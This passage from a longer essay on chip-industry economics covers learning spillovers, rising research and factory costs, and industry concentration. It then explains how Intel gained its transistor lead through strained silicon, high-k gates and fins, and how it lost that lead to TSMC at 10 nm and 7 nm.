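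Even at a weight of about 0.3, rivals' production adds a lot to a company's experience, because together they usually make far more chips than it does. Suppose, with invented market shares, that the leader has made 40% of all the chips of one type and a small competitor 10%. The leader's experience is 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58, and the competitor's is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37. Because the leader has made four times as many chips, its costs would be 36% lower than the competitor's without spillovers, but they are only 13% lower with them.

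Experience with one generation of memory chips also helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a carry-over large enough to matter in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies without production experience entered the market and five left. A generation lasted three to five years, and then the old leader had to start learning again along with everyone else.

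The averages are more reliable than the results for single generations of chips. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to drift over time for reasons other than learning, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. They also could not tell how know-how passed between firms. Partners in joint ventures seemed to learn no more from each other than from unconnected firms, although that estimate was imprecise.

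Newer data on foundries give a similar learning rate, about 22%. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues used records from 2004 to 2019 in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024) and again found strong spillovers across borders. They think customers and suppliers carry much of the knowledge. A chip designer that orders from foundries in two countries learns from both and passes some of that knowledge on. Their measure of learning also includes better equipment, so part of this spillover may be the effect of shared equipment suppliers.

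Unlike the older study, Goldberg and colleagues find that a foundry's experience with one technology lowers its costs on others. Both results could be right, since memory chips in the 1980s and foundry work in the 2010s are different businesses. But if experience now carries over, a leader keeps part of its advantage when a new generation begins.

Companies can also hold knowledge back. Goldberg and colleagues stress that much of the spillover depends on deliberate choices, such as licensing a technology or working with a foreign partner, and they found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Hatch and Mowery report that some know-how is specific to the place where engineers developed a process, so a company loses part of it even when it transfers its own process to another site. Competitors presumably get less of this know-how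 than the company's other sites do.

### Eighteen times the research

Keeping to the trend has taken more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides the combined research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The paper takes the growth rate of transistor counts as a constant 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years, so output per researcher must have fallen by a factor of 18, or by half about every ten years.

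The factor depends on which companies' research is included. Conglomerates such as Samsung and Toshiba work on much besides processors, and the factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on the adjustment for this. Counting only Intel's research gives 347, but Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* includes an objection to the whole approach. Chips had become tens of millions of times denser, so each new doubling was a far larger step than the first, and it is hardly surprising that it took more people. On this view, it is strange to treat exponential growth as normal. That is a fair criticism of the word "harder" in the title, but it doesn't affect the spending figures. With as many researchers as in 1971 and the productivity of 2014, transistor counts would have grown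 by about 2% a year instead of 35%.

Companies kept the line on the chart straight by spending more each time the next step became harder. They could afford to because chip sales were growing too.

### The case that competition prevents large leads

There is a serious argument that no chipmaker can get far ahead of a competitive industry. To jump two generations ahead, a company would need machines that nobody else had, but toolmakers recover their costs by selling to all the leading firms. It would also have to do alone much of the research that dozens of companies and their suppliers now share. If it succeeded anyway, customers, suppliers and departing engineers would take some of the know-how elsewhere. And if chips in general are like memory chips in the 1980s, much of its experience would be of little use a few years later.

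The argument fits the density record, in which no firm rose far above the trend, but it does much less to explain how far a company can fall behind. Common suppliers and spillovers give a struggling chipmaker access to what its competitors use, but the company still has to make the process work in its own factory, as Intel's five-year stall showed.

The argument also assumes that there are many competitors, and the rising cost of each generation has removed most of them.

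### Rising costs and fewer firms

A new chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. In 2017 the head of GlobalFoundries estimated that a factory for 7 nm chips would cost $10 to $12 billion and one for 5 nm chips $14 to $18 billion. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm the following year. Bown and Wang (2024) estimate that a new factory now costs around $20 billion.

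Under an old rule of thumb named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years. Factory costs have risen more slowly, from $1.5 billion to $20 billion in 26 years. That is a doubling every seven years, or about every ten after inflation. Newer factories also process more wafers, so the cost per chip has risen less than the cost per factory.

A chipmaker with many customers can more easily afford to develop a new process because it spreads the cost over more wafers. Suppose, for illustration, that a new process costs $5 billion to develop. A company that sells a million wafers made with it has to recover $5,000 from each, while one that sells 200,000 has to recover $25,000. The smaller company must charge far more for the same chip or lose money, and at some point it does better to stop developing new processes and keep selling its old ones.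 When a company drops out, the remaining ones get more orders, which makes the next generation easier for them to afford.

| Process | Companies at that level |
|---|---|
| 130 nm (around 2001) | 20 |
| 22/20 nm (around 2012) | 5 |
| Most advanced nodes in 2020 | 3 |

The first two counts come from a 2012 presentation that Gwern cites, and they make the fall look somewhat larger than it was. This is because slower companies had already had a decade to reach 130 nm by 2012, while some that would later reach 20 nm had not yet done so. If Rapidus reaches volume production as planned, it would join Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the three companies left in 2020.

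Concentration also weakens the spillovers that keep firms' costs close. In the earlier example, the leader had made four times as many chips as a small competitor, other companies had made half of the total, and the leader's costs were 13% lower than the competitor's. If the other companies disappear, the competitor can learn only from the leader. The leader has then made 80% of the chips and the competitor 20%. By the same formula, their experience is 86 and 44, and the leader's costs are 19% lower.

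### When one of the last firms stumbles

The number of firms also affects the trend. Suppose several equally advanced firms each have an independent 20% chance of failing to deliver their next process on time. The industry's best density then stalls only if they all fail at once. The last column adds a 5% chance of a problem that stops every firm, such as a late machine from a shared supplier. These probabilities are invented to show how the risk changes with the number of firms.

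| Firms level at the front | Chance that all fail separately | Chance of a stall, with a 5% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 1 | 20% | 24% |

The industry loses surprisingly little protection against delay when it shrinks from twenty firms to three. Most of the danger comes from losing the last two competitors. When there are many firms, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the suppliers they share. Common suppliers keep chipmakers technically close, but they can also delay all of them at once. For example, the long delay of EUV left the whole industry relying on multi-patterning.

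The calculation may be too pessimistic about the surviving firms, since a company with most of the world's orders can spend more on getting its next process right. But it is also too optimistic, because it assumes the firms are evenly matched. TSMC's lead over Intel and Samsung at the end of 2025 put the industry closer to the bottom row of the table than to the row for three firms.

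## How Intel kept ahead of other chipmakers until 2014

Intel's lead came largely from three changes to the transistor, which it put into production between 2003 and 2011, in most cases about three years before its rivals. Every leading chipmaker could buy the same lithography machines, but none could buy a better transistor design from a toolmaker. Shrinking a transistor had once been enough to make it faster and less power-hungry, but that benefit was disappearing, and all three changes addressed this problem.

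### Strained silicon

By the early 2000s, chipmakers could hardly make the insulating layer under the gate any thinner, because current was leaking through it. Channels, the strips of silicon between source and drain, had become so short that current also leaked along them when the transistor was off. Weiss reported in Science News that companies turned instead to straining the silicon to gain speed.

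Strain changes the spacing between silicon atoms by about 1%. According to Intel's *Strained Transistors*, electrons then behave as if they were lighter and scatter less often, so the same voltage drives more current. Chips use both n-type transistors, where electrons carry the current, and p-type transistors, where holes (gaps where electrons are missing) carry it. Stretching the channel lengthwise helps electrons, while squeezing it helps holes, so a chip needs both kinds of strain.

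Intel squeezed the channel of its p-type transistors by replacing the silicon on either side with silicon-germanium, which presses inward because germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms. Intel also covered its n-type transistors with a film of silicon nitride, which stretches the channel lengthwise.

Intel discovered the squeezing by accident. Bohr recounts in *The Invention of Uniaxial Strained Silicon Transistors at Intel* that researchers tried silicon-germanium in the 1990s solely to lower the transistor's electrical resistance. The new transistors carried more current than the models predicted, and after much argument the engineers concluded that the silicon-germanium was straining the channel. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere had already studied strained silicon (The Register, 2011), but they stretched the whole silicon layer in two directions at once, which did little for p-type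 transistors and was hard to manufacture. Intel's method improved n-type transistors by more than 10% and p-type by more than 25%.

Intel committed to its method of straining silicon in mid-2001 and shipped the first 90 nm processors in 2003. Its December 2002 conference paper mentioned strained silicon but not how Intel produced the strain, which the company explained only a year later. By January 2007, according to Bohr, almost every major chipmaker had published plans to copy the method.

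Holt (2014), Intel's head of manufacturing, told investors that in 2003 the company had been three years ahead of TSMC, Samsung, IBM and GlobalFoundries, which was then still the factories of AMD, Intel's main rival in processors. That would mean the rivals began volume production in about 2006. But a slide in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2010) had put the same lead at one to three years. The range is more believable, since four companies are unlikely to have started volume production at the same time.

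### High-k insulators and metal gates

The leaking insulator remained. A gate and the channel below it form a capacitor, and the more charge the gate can draw into the channel, the better it controls the current:

capacitance per area = constant × k / thickness

Here k is a property of the insulating material. For decades, chipmakers had used silicon dioxide and raised the capacitance by thinning it. At 1.2 nm, it was only a few atoms thick, and electrons tunnelled through. A material with a higher k can be thicker and still give the gate the same control. An engineer quoted by Physics Today estimated that the k of Intel's hafnium-based insulator was six to eight times that of silicon dioxide. At six times, a layer 7.2 nm thick would give the same capacitance as 1.2 nm of silicon dioxide, and tunnelling falls very steeply as thickness increases.

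Polysilicon, the usual gate material, does not work well on hafnium compounds, so Intel had to use metal gates, with a different metal for each type of transistor. Intel built a temporary polysilicon gate, finished the surrounding parts of the transistor, then removed the temporary gate and filled the space with metal. Removing the temporary gate also happened to increase the strain in the channel, which added to the benefit of the previous invention.

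Intel's engineers had enough evidence to commit to this design in late 2004, according to IEEE Spectrum (2007). In April 2007, Semiconductor Digest's *Re-enabling Moore's Law with re-engineered gate stacks* (2007) reported that the industry still had little agreement on which hafnium compound or metals to use. Seven months later, Intel launched 16 processors with the new transistors, according to its announcement *Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips* (2007).

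IBM appeared to be close behind. It had announced high-k transistors, developed with AMD, Sony and Toshiba, in January 2007, at the same time as Intel, and Electronic Design's *Materials Play A Key Role In Stopping Leakage* (2007) expected them in early 2008. But volume production took much longer: Holt gives Intel's lead over its four rivals as 3.5 years, which implies that the first of them reached volume production in about spring 2011. According to CNX Software's *Intel Roadmap to 2015 and Beyond*, Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, gave investors a similar account. The article adds that Samsung's Exynos 5 mobile processor also used high-k.

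TSMC first used a high-k insulator at its 28 nm node. In September 2008, it planned to start initial production in the first quarter of 2010 (TSMC, 2008), a little over two years after Intel. It announced volume production in October 2011 (TSMC, 2011), almost four years after Intel. Some of the difference is between initial and volume production, but a good part of Intel's lead over TSMC seems to have come from TSMC falling behind its schedule.

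### Fins

The third change reduced leakage along the channel. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the silicon and has little control over current that passes deeper down. In Intel's tri-gate transistor, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate covering its top and both sides, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. The gate can then shut the current off more completely, and the transistor can run at a lower voltage.

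A fin also fits more channel into the same area. Intel's first fins were 34 nm high, about 8 nm wide and spaced 60 nm apart, so the gate covered 34 + 8 + 34 = 76 nm of silicon surface for every 60 nm of chip width, about a quarter more than on a flat transistor. In the next generation, the fins were 42 nm high and 42 nm apart, so the two sides alone gave twice the flat width. Designers could use fewer fins per transistor, which made the cells smaller.

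In a slide in Puppala (2011), Intel claimed to have "invented" its versions of the two earlier changes, but only to have been "first to implement" the fin. Semiconductor Digest reported from Intel's 2011 developer conference that the company had chosen fins in 2008. The new transistors were 37% faster than Intel's 32 nm transistors at low voltage, or used half the power at the same speed, at 2 to 3% higher cost. Volume production began in late 2011, and processors using them went on sale in April 2012.

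In November 2014, Holt estimated this lead at about 3.5 years, a projection based on rivals' public statements. Jones (2014), in *Intel 2014 Investor Meeting and 14nm Status*, thought Intel's rivals had "essentially 'caught up'" because they were preparing for production, though Samsung and GlobalFoundries reportedly still had trouble with yield. Holt's projection was about right, since fin transistors from Samsung and TSMC reached the mass market in 2015, in the phone processor that both made for Apple.

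| Change | Intel in volume | Rivals in volume | Intel's time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 2003 | about 2004 to 2006 | 1 to 3 years |
| High-k and metal gate | late 2007 | about spring 2011; TSMC October 2011 | 3.5 to 4 years |
| Fins | late 2011 | 2015 | about 3.5 years |

Most of these dates come from Intel, which had a strong incentive to make itself look good. But the writer in Semiconductor Digest, who took chips apart for a living, checked Intel's version of the list in 2011 and disputed only an occasional month. Each rival's delay is harder to determine because Holt put all four rivals on one line.

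### From the laboratory to the factory

From the mid-1990s, Intel brought out a new process about every two years, which was possible only because work on several generations overlapped. In Bohr's account, a research group in Oregon tried out ideas years before anyone needed them. Some of its members then joined engineers from process development in a temporary team, which chose the features of the next generation. The developers turned these into a complete process and ran it in moderate volume before handing it over to the large factories. The temporary team was probably the most important part of this arrangement, because the people who had discovered an effect kept working on it while others worked out how to use it in manufacturing.

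Intel took about two years to go from a firm decision to production with strained silicon, and about three years with each of the other two changes. A rival that waited to see the new transistor in a product before committing would need about as long, so even an equally capable company would be two or three years late. That delay would account for most of the lead in the table. The rivals had research of their own, but they committed later.

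Intel also avoided changing its processor design and its manufacturing process at the same time. Under a schedule it called tick-tock, it moved an existing design to a new process one year (the tick) and introduced a new design on that process the next (the tock). When a chip failed after a tick, engineers could check the process first, because they already knew the design worked. The schedule also gave Intel something new to sell every year.

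Intel's other factories then had to reproduce the process. Hatch and Mowery found that some of the know-how stays at the site where engineers developed it. To deal with this, Intel required each factory to install the same machines as the development site, use the same settings and make no changes on its own, a policy it called Copy Exactly. Factories lost some local improvements, but engineers did not have to rediscover the causes of low yields at every site. For the 45 nm process, Intel (2007) planned to begin large-scale production in Oregon and Arizona in the second half of 2007 and in Israel in the first half of 2008. By 2010 the company reported that a new process reached a given output in half the time this had once taken.

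### A company that was its own customer

Chips for personal computers and servers paid for all this. According to *Intel's Fall from Grace* in Communications of the ACM, 85 to 95% of PCs were built around Intel's processor family and Microsoft's software for decades, and Intel's share of data-centre processors was up to 90%. In 2014 Intel expected to spend about $11 billion on research and development, roughly a fifth of its $55.9 billion revenue, according to its *Form 8-K* (2014). AMD made compatible processors but sold far fewer. In 2008 it concluded that it could not keep up with the investment and gave up its factories, which became GlobalFoundries.

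Intel also benefited from designing the chips it manufactured. Jones points out that until shortly before 2014 Intel used its processes only for its own processors, so it could concentrate on fast transistors, while TSMC had to serve customers with very different needs. Intel could also impose rules on its own designers that outside designers would probably have refused. Jones believed that on Intel's 14 nm process, the wires in the eight finest layers could run only in straight lines, in one direction per layer, because Intel printed them by spacer patterning. The drawback of making only its own chips was that Intel's factories depended on how well those chips sold, but this mattered little while PC sales were strong.

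### Why the density chart looked ordinary

Intel's rivals were 3.5 years behind it in adopting fins, but much closer in transistor density. Intel's 14 nm process of 2014 was only about 1.3 times as dense as theirs, whereas a 3.5-year lead in density would have made it 3.4 times as dense, at one doubling every two years. The rivals kept shrinking their old kind of transistor while Intel moved to a new one, so the companies stayed fairly close in density but differed in speed and power.

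The new transistors helped keep density rising, because packing transistors more tightly is of little use if the chip overheats. They kept Intel on the trend but not above it, so the chart shows a straight line through a decade of unusual inventions.

The size of Intel's density lead depended partly on whether processes were compared by node name or by date. Jones noticed that by 2014 Intel had changed its own density chart from comparing nodes with similar names to comparing processes by date. The old chart showed Intel lagging at first and then pulling ahead, while the new one showed it leading throughout. Both could be accurate because Intel reached each node earlier, so its process could be less dense than a rival's process of the same name and still be the densest in production when it appeared.

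Intel's early start with fins eventually gave it a lead in density. When TSMC added fins to its 20 nm process, it kept the same gate and wire spacing and called the result 16 nm. EE Journal's *Intel's Semiconductor Secrets* (2017) reports that the foundries' 20, 16 and 14 nm processes all had about the same density. The foundries had used a generation to add fins, which Intel already had, so Intel could use its 14 nm generation to increase density.

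### The three-year lead claimed in 2017

In March 2017, the executive in charge of Intel's manufacturing wrote in *Moore's Law: setting the record straight* that the company still had "about a three-year lead in process technology" (Smith, 2017). Smith reasoned that Intel had shipped 14 nm chips since 2014, while its rivals were only then bringing out processes of similar density, under the name 10 nm.

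This is a fair measure of Intel's lead in 2014, but not of its position in 2017, when rivals were catching up with that process and Intel had nothing denser in production. VentureBeat reported that Qualcomm had already chosen Samsung's 10 nm process for its Snapdragon 835 processor. By the end of 2017, TSMC's best process was 1.4 times as dense as Intel's.

EE Journal objected for a different reason, and concluded that the real gap was "probably significantly less" than three years. Intel's first chips on a new process were its own processors, designed alongside that process, whereas a foundry's first chips might be designed by an outside customer. The magazine therefore compared FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, because both Intel and the foundries made them. Intel was behind in that market, as its 14 nm FPGAs were only just starting to ship, long after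 Xilinx had shipped similar chips made on TSMC's 16 nm process.

Intel may well still have had the fastest transistors. It claimed a lead of more than 20% for its improved 14 nm process over the best competing 14 and 16 nm processes, but that comparison left out its rivals' new 10 nm processes.

Intel based its claim to a continuing lead on its 10 nm process, which it called a full generation ahead of other chipmakers' 10 nm processes but did not use in volume production until 2019. Even if the process had arrived on schedule, it would probably not have kept Intel three years ahead in density, since TSMC came close to matching its density in 2018.

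## How Intel fell behind and TSMC moved ahead

Intel lost its lead because its 10 nm process, due in 2016, did not reach volume production until 2019. TSMC brought out two new processes in the meantime, at roughly its usual pace. Intel's next process, 7 nm, was also late.

### The first delay

From 1999 to 2011, Intel began production on a new process every two years, according to the dates in Shilov's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (2018). The 14 nm process broke this pattern. In October 2013 Brian Krzanich, who had become chief executive that May, delayed its first processors by a quarter because the chips had too many defects. The Register's *Krzanich* (2013) quotes his explanation that engineers add fixes to a process in groups, sometimes six or seven at once, and run wafers to see how many more chips work. Sometimes the yield doesn't improve and they have to try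 something else. Electronics360 reported that Krzanich called the delay "a small blip in schedule."

According to AnandTech, Intel launched its 22 nm chips in the second quarter of 2012 and its 14 nm chips two and a half years later, in the last quarter of 2014.

By then Intel had set its goals for 10 nm. Murthy Renduchintala, its chief engineering officer, told investors in 2018 that the company had defined the process in early 2014, according to MacSurfer. This was a few months after the "blip", when Intel had barely begun to make 14 nm chips. The company therefore committed to an even larger increase in density before it knew how much trouble the increase at 14 nm would cause.

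### Three years late

| When Intel gave the date | Expected volume production of 10 nm chips |
|---|---|
| Original plan | second half of 2016 |
| July 2015 | second half of 2017 |
| By early 2018 | second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |
| Actual start | June 2019 |

When Krzanich announced the first of these delays in July 2015, he admitted that Intel's interval between processes was now "closer to 2.5 years than two" (Intel's call with analysts). He blamed the increasing difficulty of lithography and the growing number of multi-patterning steps (CDRinfo, 2015), problems that Intel made little progress on for another three years.

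To fill the gap, Intel added a third generation of 14 nm processors, which ended its tick-tock schedule of alternating new processes and new designs. It also kept refining the 14 nm process, and by 2018 it said performance had improved by more than 70% since the first 14 nm products. These improvements kept its products competitive but also made the delay easier to tolerate.

In January 2018 Intel confirmed that it was shipping 10 nm chips in small volumes. They were dual-core laptop processors, some without working graphics, and Intel would not tell Shilov who was buying them. On an earnings call on 26 April (*INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call*, 2018), Krzanich moved volume production to 2019 because yields were improving more slowly than expected. He also insisted that Intel "absolutely" had process leadership, since its 10 nm chips were the densest anyone was shipping. The density claim was true,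 but Intel could not yet make the chips economically, and TSMC began mass production of its 7 nm chips that same month.

Intel started volume production of 10 nm chips in June 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to Launch 7nm Process in 2021, 7nm Xe Graphics Architecture*. This date slightly overstates Intel's progress, because the first chips were for laptops. Intel (2020) planned its first 10 nm server processor for the end of 2020 and its first 10 nm desktop processor for the second half of 2021, almost seven years after its first 14 nm chips.

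### What Intel tried to do at 10 nm

Intel wanted 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process in one step. Its target for 14 nm had been a 2.4-fold increase, and Krzanich said foundries usually increased density by a factor of 1.5 to 2.0 per step. A 2.7-fold increase means shrinking everything to about 61% of its old length, compared with 71% for a doubling.

WikiChip thinks Intel tried to make each process so much denser to make up for the longer time between processes. This fits Intel's own argument in 2017 that larger steps at longer intervals kept Moore's law on course. But a larger step is more likely to be late, and a delay gives a company reason to make the next step even larger.

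The wiring was the hardest part to print. Intel's finest wires repeated every 36 nm, just below the 40 nm limit of one pass of spacer patterning, so they needed two passes, known as quadruple patterning. Intel used it on the two lowest wiring layers and on the fins. According to Cadence, no earlier logic process had used it on three layers. Krzanich told analysts that some features took four, five or six rounds of patterning.

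Such narrow wires also conduct badly if they are made of copper. The resistance of a wire is

resistance = resistivity × length / cross-section

and copper's resistivity is less than a third of cobalt's, so copper ought to win easily. But copper atoms drift when a strong current pushes them, and eventually leave a gap, so manufacturers line the wire with a barrier a few nanometres thick that they cannot make much thinner. If the barrier is 3 nm thick on each side, a wire 18 nm wide has only 12 nm of copper in it. Cobalt needs a film of about 1 nm, which leaves 16 nm. Electrons in copper also travel about 40 nm between collisions, so in a narrower wire they keep hitting the sides, which raises the resistance further. In cobalt they travel only about 10 nm. WikiChip concludes that Intel had reached the width at which cobalt becomes the better conductor. Intel used it for the two lowest wiring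 layers, which no company had done in volume production.

At 10 nm, Intel also moved each gate's electrical contact to directly above the working part of the transistor, right beside the source and drain contacts. Normally the gate extends beyond the channel and the contact sits on the extension, where a small misalignment does no harm. To keep the contacts from touching, Intel capped the gates with one material and the source and drain contacts with another, so that etching through one kind of cap leaves the other intact. According to WikiChip, this added three manufacturing steps and made cells about 10% smaller.

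### Why the changes were worse together

A chip works only if every step has worked, so losses multiply. Suppose five new techniques each ruin 20% of the chips, independently of one another. The share that survives all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. With only two new techniques it would be 64%. To get 80% of chips working with all five, each technique has to succeed about 96% of the time. (These figures are invented, as Intel did not publish its yields.)

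Introducing several new techniques at once also makes a fault harder to trace. If a contact fails, the cause may be the etch, the cobalt, or a wire that quadruple patterning has misplaced by a few nanometres. In MarketWatch's *How did Intel lose its Silicon Valley crown?* (2020), the analyst Nathan Brookwood described the difficulty of having "that many variables" when "something is not right". He thought Intel had put too much into both the 14 nm and the 10 nm process.

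Multi-patterning also slowed the repairs. Each extra round of patterning keeps a wafer in the factory longer, and engineers usually have to wait for finished wafers to see whether a fix has worked. If a wafer takes 12 weeks, they can try four fixes in a row in a year, but only three if it takes 17. Intel could test several fixes at once on different wafers, but a fix that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it.

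It isn't clear which change did the most damage. Krzanich blamed multi-patterning and said the transistors worked. Three months later, Renduchintala spoke more broadly of the difficulty of "delivering on all the revolutionary modules" in the process, according to SemiWiki.

An analyst asked Krzanich in April 2018 why Intel did not abandon 10 nm and go straight to 7 nm, where EUV would replace much of the multi-patterning. Krzanich replied that engineers would apply what they learned at 10 nm to 7 nm, and that about 80% of the equipment could move from one process to the next. Shilov inferred from Intel's plans that the company also kept 10 nm because its executives did not think EUV would be ready in 2019.

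### TSMC's smaller steps

TSMC reached nearly the same density as Intel's 10 nm process more than a year earlier, with the same kind of lithography machine.

| | Intel 10 nm | TSMC 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production | June 2019 | April 2018 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 100.8 | 90.6 |
| Increase over the firm's previous process | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Distance between gates | 54 nm | 57 nm |
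| Distance between finest wires | 36 nm | 40 nm |
| Quadruple patterning | fins and two wiring layers | fins only |
| EUV | none | none |

According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*, TSMC shrank its wire pitch no further than 40 nm so that double patterning would be enough. It used quadruple patterning for the fins, but fins are long parallel ridges, the kind of pattern spacers produce most easily. TSMC used cobalt too, in the contacts to the transistors. By accepting about a tenth less density than Intel was aiming for, TSMC avoided much of the difficulty.

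TSMC had also split the work into two steps. Its 10 nm process, which went into volume production in 2017, was meant from the start to be short-lived and to give the company the experience it needed for 7 nm. Most of the shrinking came in the 10 nm step, which reduced the spacing between wires from 64 nm to 42 nm and between gates from 90 nm to 66 nm. The 7 nm step hardly changed the wire spacing. Closer gates and wires increased density only about 1.2 times in that step, and the remaining factor of 1.4 came from more compact cells, which TSMC could build partly because its fins were now taller and each carried more current. From its 16 nm process to 7 nm, TSMC increased density about 3.1 times, which is more than Intel attempted. But TSMC could sell chips made with the intermediate 10 nm process and fix one set of problems before taking on the next.

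TSMC's customers encouraged it to choose steps that it could finish on time. Apple releases new iPhones every autumn and used TSMC's 10 nm process for them in 2017, 7 nm in 2018 and 5 nm in 2020. A process that was six months late would have missed the year's main product. Phone processors also suit a new process because small chips are less likely to contain defects.

Being a foundry gave TSMC a wide range of designs to learn from. It completed more than 40 customer designs for the 7 nm process in 2018 and expected over 100 more in 2019, for phones, game consoles, graphics chips and networking equipment (TSMC's annual report). In *2018 Business Overview*, TSMC told shareholders that it had reached high volume at least a year ahead of anyone else. The claim holds for Intel, which started 14 months later. TSMC also pointed out in the letter that the most advanced logic process was available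 to the whole industry for the first time (TSMC); until then, the best process had usually been available only to Intel.

### When to adopt EUV

TSMC introduced EUV on a process that already worked. It began trial production of N7+, a second version of its 7 nm process, in August 2018 and volume production in the second quarter of 2019. N7+ used EUV for up to four layers and was 15 to 20% denser than the original 7 nm process, according to Shilov's *TSMC* (2019). By October 2019, its yields were similar to those of the original (TSMC, 2019). If EUV had failed, customers could have stayed on the original process, and TSMC would have lost only a modest improvement. After gaining experience on a few layers, TSMC used EUV far more heavily in its 5 nm process in 2020.

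Intel planned to start using EUV with its 7 nm process, which was completely new. Having learned from its troubles, it lowered its target for the increase in density from 2.7 times to 2.4, and by 2019 to 2. The first 7 nm product, a graphics chip for data centres, was due in 2021.

On 23 July 2020, Intel announced that the yield of its 7 nm process was about twelve months behind its internal target and that its 7 nm processors would be about six months late. Bob Swan, Krzanich's successor, said that engineers had found the defect responsible and saw no fundamental obstacle. He now expected the first products in late 2022 or early 2023. As a precaution, Intel was prepared to have them made in "our fabs or somebody else's," as Pressman reported in *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement* (2020). Intel already bought some of its simpler chips from foundries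 but had always made its leading processors itself.

Pat Gelsinger, who replaced Swan in early 2021, gave a fuller explanation that March, quoted in *Intel IDM 2.0* (McLellan, 2021). EUV was immature when Intel designed the 7 nm process, so engineers limited its use, which made the process more complicated. The 10 nm delay then pushed 7 nm back while EUV matured, leaving Intel "on the wrong side of the EUV maturity curve." Intel redesigned the process and more than doubled its use of EUV.

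Intel's original decision to limit its use of EUV at 7 nm was more reasonable than it looks. In 2015, AnandTech inferred from the two-year interval Intel hoped for that 7 nm would arrive in 2019, and relying heavily on EUV for a process due then would have been a gamble. The mistake was to keep a design meant for 2019 when the process was going to arrive two or more years later. Gelsinger did not attribute the defect of July 2020 to the limited use of EUV, although using more EUV would have simplified the process and left fewer places for defects to arise.

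The delay to Intel's 7 nm process may have kept the company from regaining the lead early. The process, which Intel renamed Intel 4, was a third denser in high-performance cells than TSMC's 5 nm process, the best that TSMC had in production in 2021. By the time Intel reached volume production in 2023, TSMC had moved on to 3 nm.

### Did TSMC leap ahead?

Intel's transistor density did not change between 2014 and 2019, while TSMC's kept rising. TSMC's best process had about 29 million transistors per square millimetre at the end of 2014 and 90.6 million at the end of 2018, a doubling every 2.4 years. Over the six years to 2020, its density doubled every 2.7 years, a little slower than Moore's law.

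If Intel had matched TSMC's rate of improvement from 2014 on, it would have reached about 117 by the end of 2018 and stayed ahead. It would also have stayed ahead if it had delivered its own 10 nm process by then.

TSMC's transistor density rose by a factor of 1.7 between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, as the company caught up after a slower period. Over the previous three years, density had risen by a factor of only 1.8, partly because TSMC had spent a generation adding fins to its transistors without packing them more tightly. A chart that starts in 2017 leaves out those years and makes the 2018 gain look like a leap.

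Intel was the company that tried to leap ahead. Its original plan for 10 nm would have increased density 2.7 times in about two years, well above the trend. At the end of 2016, Intel would have had about 3.5 times TSMC's density, a wider lead than TSMC ever had over Intel. The 10 nm step looks ordinary only when measured over the three-year interval introduced in the revised schedule of July 2015.

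### Why Intel stopped

Intel's own people mostly blame overreach. Krzanich said in 2018 that the company "bit off a little too much." Bohr, on retiring in 2019, told The Oregonian that "we kind of overshot," according to MarketWatch. Swan said that Intel had set "a more and more aggressive goal" as the work was getting harder, after years of "defying the odds," as Pressman reported in *Intel's New CEO Blames Years-Long Chip Delay on Being Too 'Aggressive'* (2019). Executives would rather admit to ambition than to incompetence, but TSMC's 7 nm process supports their explanation. It used the same generation of lithography, stopped just short of the most difficult patterning, and arrived more than a year earlier at nearly the same density.

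That comparison is also evidence against the view that Intel fell behind because it lacked EUV. Communications of the ACM argues that Intel greatly overestimated its ability to reach 10 nm and then 7 nm without it. This is only partly right, because Intel always planned to use some EUV at 7 nm, and it needed EUV at 10 nm only because of the density it had chosen. No chipmaker could have used EUV in volume in 2016 anyway. Caution about EUV explains part of the 7 nm delay, but that caution was a sensible choice until the earlier delay made it a bad one.

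Michael Bruck, a former chief of staff to Intel's chief executive Andrew Grove, argues in the South China Morning Post's *How a decision 15 years ago contributed to Intel's fall from grace* that Intel lost its lead when Apple chose another company's processor architecture for the iPhone. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year, while the phone industry sold billions of devices, so TSMC gained more manufacturing experience and its costs fell faster.

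Phone orders helped to pay for TSMC's new processes, but the timing does not fit this explanation well. Intel was about three and a half years ahead with fins from 2011, well into the smartphone boom. Samsung, which made the iPhone's processors before TSMC did, also fell behind TSMC. Intel was not short of money when it stalled. In 2018 it expected to invest about $14.5 billion in factories and equipment, some of it for memory chips, whereas TSMC (2019) had originally budgeted $10 to $11 billion for 2019. Intel's failure to win the smartphone market made TSMC a stronger rival, but more orders would not have made Intel's 10 nm chips work in 2016.

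The job cuts and departures that critics of Intel's management point to came too late to have caused the 10 nm delay. Intel set its 10 nm goals in early 2014 and announced the first delay in July 2015, while Bohr and Bill Holt, the head of manufacturing, were both still there. Krzanich cut 12,000 jobs, 11% of the workforce, in April 2016, and Holt retired that year. The analyst Dan Hutcheson told MarketWatch that managing research teams had long been Intel's great advantage and that such departures may have left a vacuum. The cuts may also have slowed Intel's recovery.

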